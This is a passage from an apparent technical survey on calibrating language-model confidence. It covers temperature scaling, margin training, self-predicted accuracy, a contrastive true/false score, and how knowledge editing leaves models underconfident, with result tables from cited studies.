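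Temperature scaling over a list of candidates is a partial exception, because it can reorder answers to different questions. Suppose one question has two candidates with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another has one candidate at 0.65 and 35 others at 0.01 each. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.19, so the second question's top answer now has the lower confidence. The new order depends on the other candidates' scores, which base confidence mostly doesn't reflect, and it may be better or worse than the old one. Temperature scaling still can't separate the model's mistakes from its correct answers if nothing in the scores distinguishes them.

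### Early results on question answering

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested such corrections on questions about science, common sense and short passages of text. Their main model was UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with further training on question answering. They gave the same further training to GPT-2 and to BART, which is an encoder-decoder model like T5. They calculated confidence as the answer's probability divided by the total probability of all the candidates. This is much as on BEAR, except that the model could read the candidates in the prompt.

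The researchers first trained the models to score the correct candidate above each wrong one by a fixed margin. Then they fitted a temperature. These are the ECE values on multiple-choice datasets that they had kept out of both steps:

| Model and questions | Before | After margin training | With temperature too |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion, mixed questions | 0.095 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
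| UnifiedQA, 3 billion, harder questions | 0.222 | 0.144 | 0.075 |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion, mixed questions | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| BART, 0.4 billion, mixed questions | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| GPT-2, 0.7 billion, mixed questions | 0.243 | 0.123 | 0.067 |

For the smaller UnifiedQA model, margin training barely changed accuracy, which was about 77% on the mixed questions and 43% on the harder ones.

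Jiang and colleagues also tried adding up the probabilities of several wordings of each answer, since a model might give "devoted" 0.04 and its synonym "dedicated" 0.94. This helped less than temperature scaling on the harder questions (0.122 against 0.075). Adding a Wikipedia passage to the prompt also helped less (0.130). When the model had to find the answer in a passage instead of choosing from a list, no method helped much.

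These ECE values are not comparable with those on BEAR, because they cover every candidate, not just the model's choice. One candidate per question is right and the probabilities sum to one, so average confidence across candidates always equals average accuracy. Overconfidence in the top answer is therefore accompanied by underconfidence in the others. The improvements are still good evidence that the original probabilities were too extreme.

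### Does one temperature fit every kind of question?

Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.35 on their training datasets, but the best value for the new datasets was 1.13. As a result, the correction changed the model from overconfident to underconfident on the new datasets. In the Uganda example, the confidence in Kampala would be 0.56 at a temperature of 1.35 and 0.61 at 1.13. That difference is fairly small, and the correction still lowered the error.

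Recent work is less encouraging. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) says that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines recalibration across domains for models used as judges, also notes that calibration often gets worse when the data change.

A single temperature is also unlikely to help when a model is equally confident on two subjects but more accurate on one, as in the earlier example of well-documented and obscure facts.

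Discrimination varies between domains too. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) measured the distance between the confidences of right and wrong answers in different domains of TriviaQA. For Mistral, it ranged from 1.43 to 2.34 standard deviations, which corresponds to AUROC values of about 0.84 to 0.95 if the confidences are normally distributed. An overall ECE doesn't show this difference, and temperature scaling is unlikely to remove it.

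Fitting more parameters does not always give better results. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compared a single temperature with two more flexible methods on short-answer questions. One sets a temperature for each token position, and the other fits a scale and a shift for every token in the vocabulary. The single temperature did better. Lamb and colleagues argue that the other methods use their extra flexibility to fit common filler words, which have little to do with whether an answer is right.

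Their temperature also improved discrimination, which is possible because it changes the token probabilities before the model writes its answers, and therefore how often different wordings of the same answer appear. However, they fitted it separately for each model and dataset, so the study provides no evidence that a temperature fitted to one would work for another.

Fitting a separate temperature for each BEAR relation would leave little data for some fits, since the one-to-one relations have only 60 facts each. It would be more useful to fit one temperature on half of the relations and test it on the rest. The right temperature also depends on the length of the answer list. A model that is overconfident on BEAR but underconfident with four options needs a temperature above 1 for the first test and below 1 for the second.

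### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A formula for adjusting confidence uses only the model's scores, but a model trained to judge itself could also use the content of the question. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models in this way on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic.

Each model received a question with its options and had to predict its accuracy before answering. Accuracy here means the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The prediction came from a small add-on to the network, and the test topics were different from the training topics. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. (The comparison is a little uneven, since the first figure comes from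 a written number and the second from the add-on.)

The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, how concentrated the model's probabilities were:

$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

The concentration is 0 if all $K$ options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. It doesn't depend on which option is correct. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the concentration is 0.88. The model's accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

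On arithmetic, where the test problems were very similar to the training problems, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy, compared with 0.84 for concentration. On new medical topics, concentration had the higher correlation, at 0.94 against 0.81. The model predicted high accuracy on many questions where it gave the correct option almost no probability. It also never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), although a predictor that detected confident errors should often give values close to zero.

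When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic with questions about science or medicine, the models' predictions switched from following accuracy to following concentration. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the prediction followed concentration instead of accuracy, although the correlation was only moderate (0.49).

Confident errors go undetected because a model that has learned a false fact from its training text may favour it as strongly as a true one, so the probabilities look the same. Further training can teach the model that an answer is usually right when it receives most of the probability. This rule is useful on new topics but fails on these errors. Training can also teach the model which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer might learn, but this helps only on similar questions.

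Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model. This claim goes beyond their data, which cover fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. But it is a good reason to doubt that a model with low calibration error on familiar topics will also have low error on unfamiliar ones.

### Comparing "true" with "false"

Another approach gets more information from the model without training it. Srey and colleagues, whose English and Hindi results came up earlier, score the same claim twice, once after an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:" and once after the corresponding one with "false". They average the difference over five pairs of introductions and call the result the contrastive factual posterior:

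$$\hat\eta(y) = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\log q(y \mid \text{true}_k) - \log q(y \mid \text{false}_k)}{L} + \alpha\right)$$

Here $y$ is the claim, $L$ is its length in tokens, and $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns log odds into a probability. The constant $\alpha$ is the log odds that a claim is true before the model scores it, which is zero if true and false claims are equally common.

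Rare words lower both scores by similar amounts, so much of their effect cancels in the contrast. The contrast separated true claims from false ones better than either score alone (AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.631 and 0.603), a gain that rescaling a single score couldn't produce.

These are averages over 12 pairs of base and tuned models and eight languages:

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
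|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive factual posterior | 0.115 | 0.2405 | 0.689 |
| Probability of "True" against "False" when asked directly | 0.206 | 0.2688 | 0.694 |
| Probability of the claim itself | 0.129 | 0.2641 | 0.567 |

The new score had the lowest average ECE, but the claim's own probability had a lower ECE in six of the eight languages. The new score's advantage on average came mainly from Hindi and Thai, where it was weak at separating true claims from false ones.

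The Brier score of 0.2405 is also barely better than what a constant confidence would score. If half the claims are true, assigning every claim a confidence of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, so the skill score is about 0.04.

The claims are balanced between true and false. They come from an English dataset, and *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that 50% of its statements are true in five topics and 53% in the sixth, so the baseline is 0.250 to three decimal places. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) describes the translation into seven other languages. It lists Indonesian where Srey and colleagues list Hindi, but this doesn't affect the balance, because translating a claim doesn't change whether it is true.

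Weak discrimination explains part of the poor Brier score. If the evidence for true and false claims follows normal distributions of equal width, even a perfectly calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.689 would only achieve a Brier score of about 0.22. Dividing by length probably explains some of the rest. Suppose a seven-token claim is more likely after "true" by 1.4 in total log probability, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.80. Dividing by seven reduces the difference to 0.2 and the confidence to 0.55. Scores this close to 0.5 can have a low ECE on balanced data but be of little use for deciding which claims to trust.

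The method also depends on knowing how common true claims are. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% and left $\alpha$ at zero, the ECE rose to about 0.4 at the extremes. With the correct $\alpha$, it fell as low as 0.04, while the AUROC stayed the same. Like the shift in Platt scaling, $\alpha$ moves scores from around 0.5 to around the true average.

### Confidence in edited facts

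Developers can also change single facts in a trained model, which is called knowledge editing. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the model's confidence. The study replaced true facts with false ones, such as changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, and counted the new answer as correct. A model is therefore well calibrated in this study if its confidence matches how often it gives the edited answer rather than the true one.

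The table shows results for ROME, a method that finds the parameters most involved in recalling a fact and changes them. The questions are rewordings of the prompt used for the edit. A negative signed error means underconfidence:

| Model | Accuracy of base model, before / after | Signed error of base model | Signed error of assistant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18% / 53% | −0.03 / −0.10 | +0.10 / +0.03 |
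| Llama 3 8B | 25% / 69% | −0.12 / −0.14 | +0.04 / −0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% / 67% | −0.03 / −0.16 | −0.02 / −0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% / 38% | −0.02 / −0.02 | +0.05 / −0.01 |

Accuracy rose more than confidence in all eight models, though only very slightly more in the base version of Mistral. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that this is because an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, so nothing raises its probability to match how often the model gives it. With the exact wording used for the edit, Llama 3.2 3B was right 98% of the time and underconfident by only 0.05.

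Another editing method, MEND, often failed to change the answer, and its effect on confidence was less predictable. The assistant version of Llama 2 gave the new answer to only 14% of the reworded questions after a MEND edit and was overconfident by 0.21. (The tables also include Qwen2.5, but its accuracy before editing is zero on every set of prompts. That looks like a scoring problem, so its before-and-after comparison means little.)

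Editing facts in a model is not a remedy for overconfidence. On reworded questions, it often left the calibration error unchanged or increased it, because the models went from mildly miscalibrated to clearly underconfident. Editing could also interfere with the other corrections. If a developer fits a temperature above 1 to an overconfident assistant and then edits some facts, the temperature will lower confidence in the edited answers, even though editing may already have made it too low.
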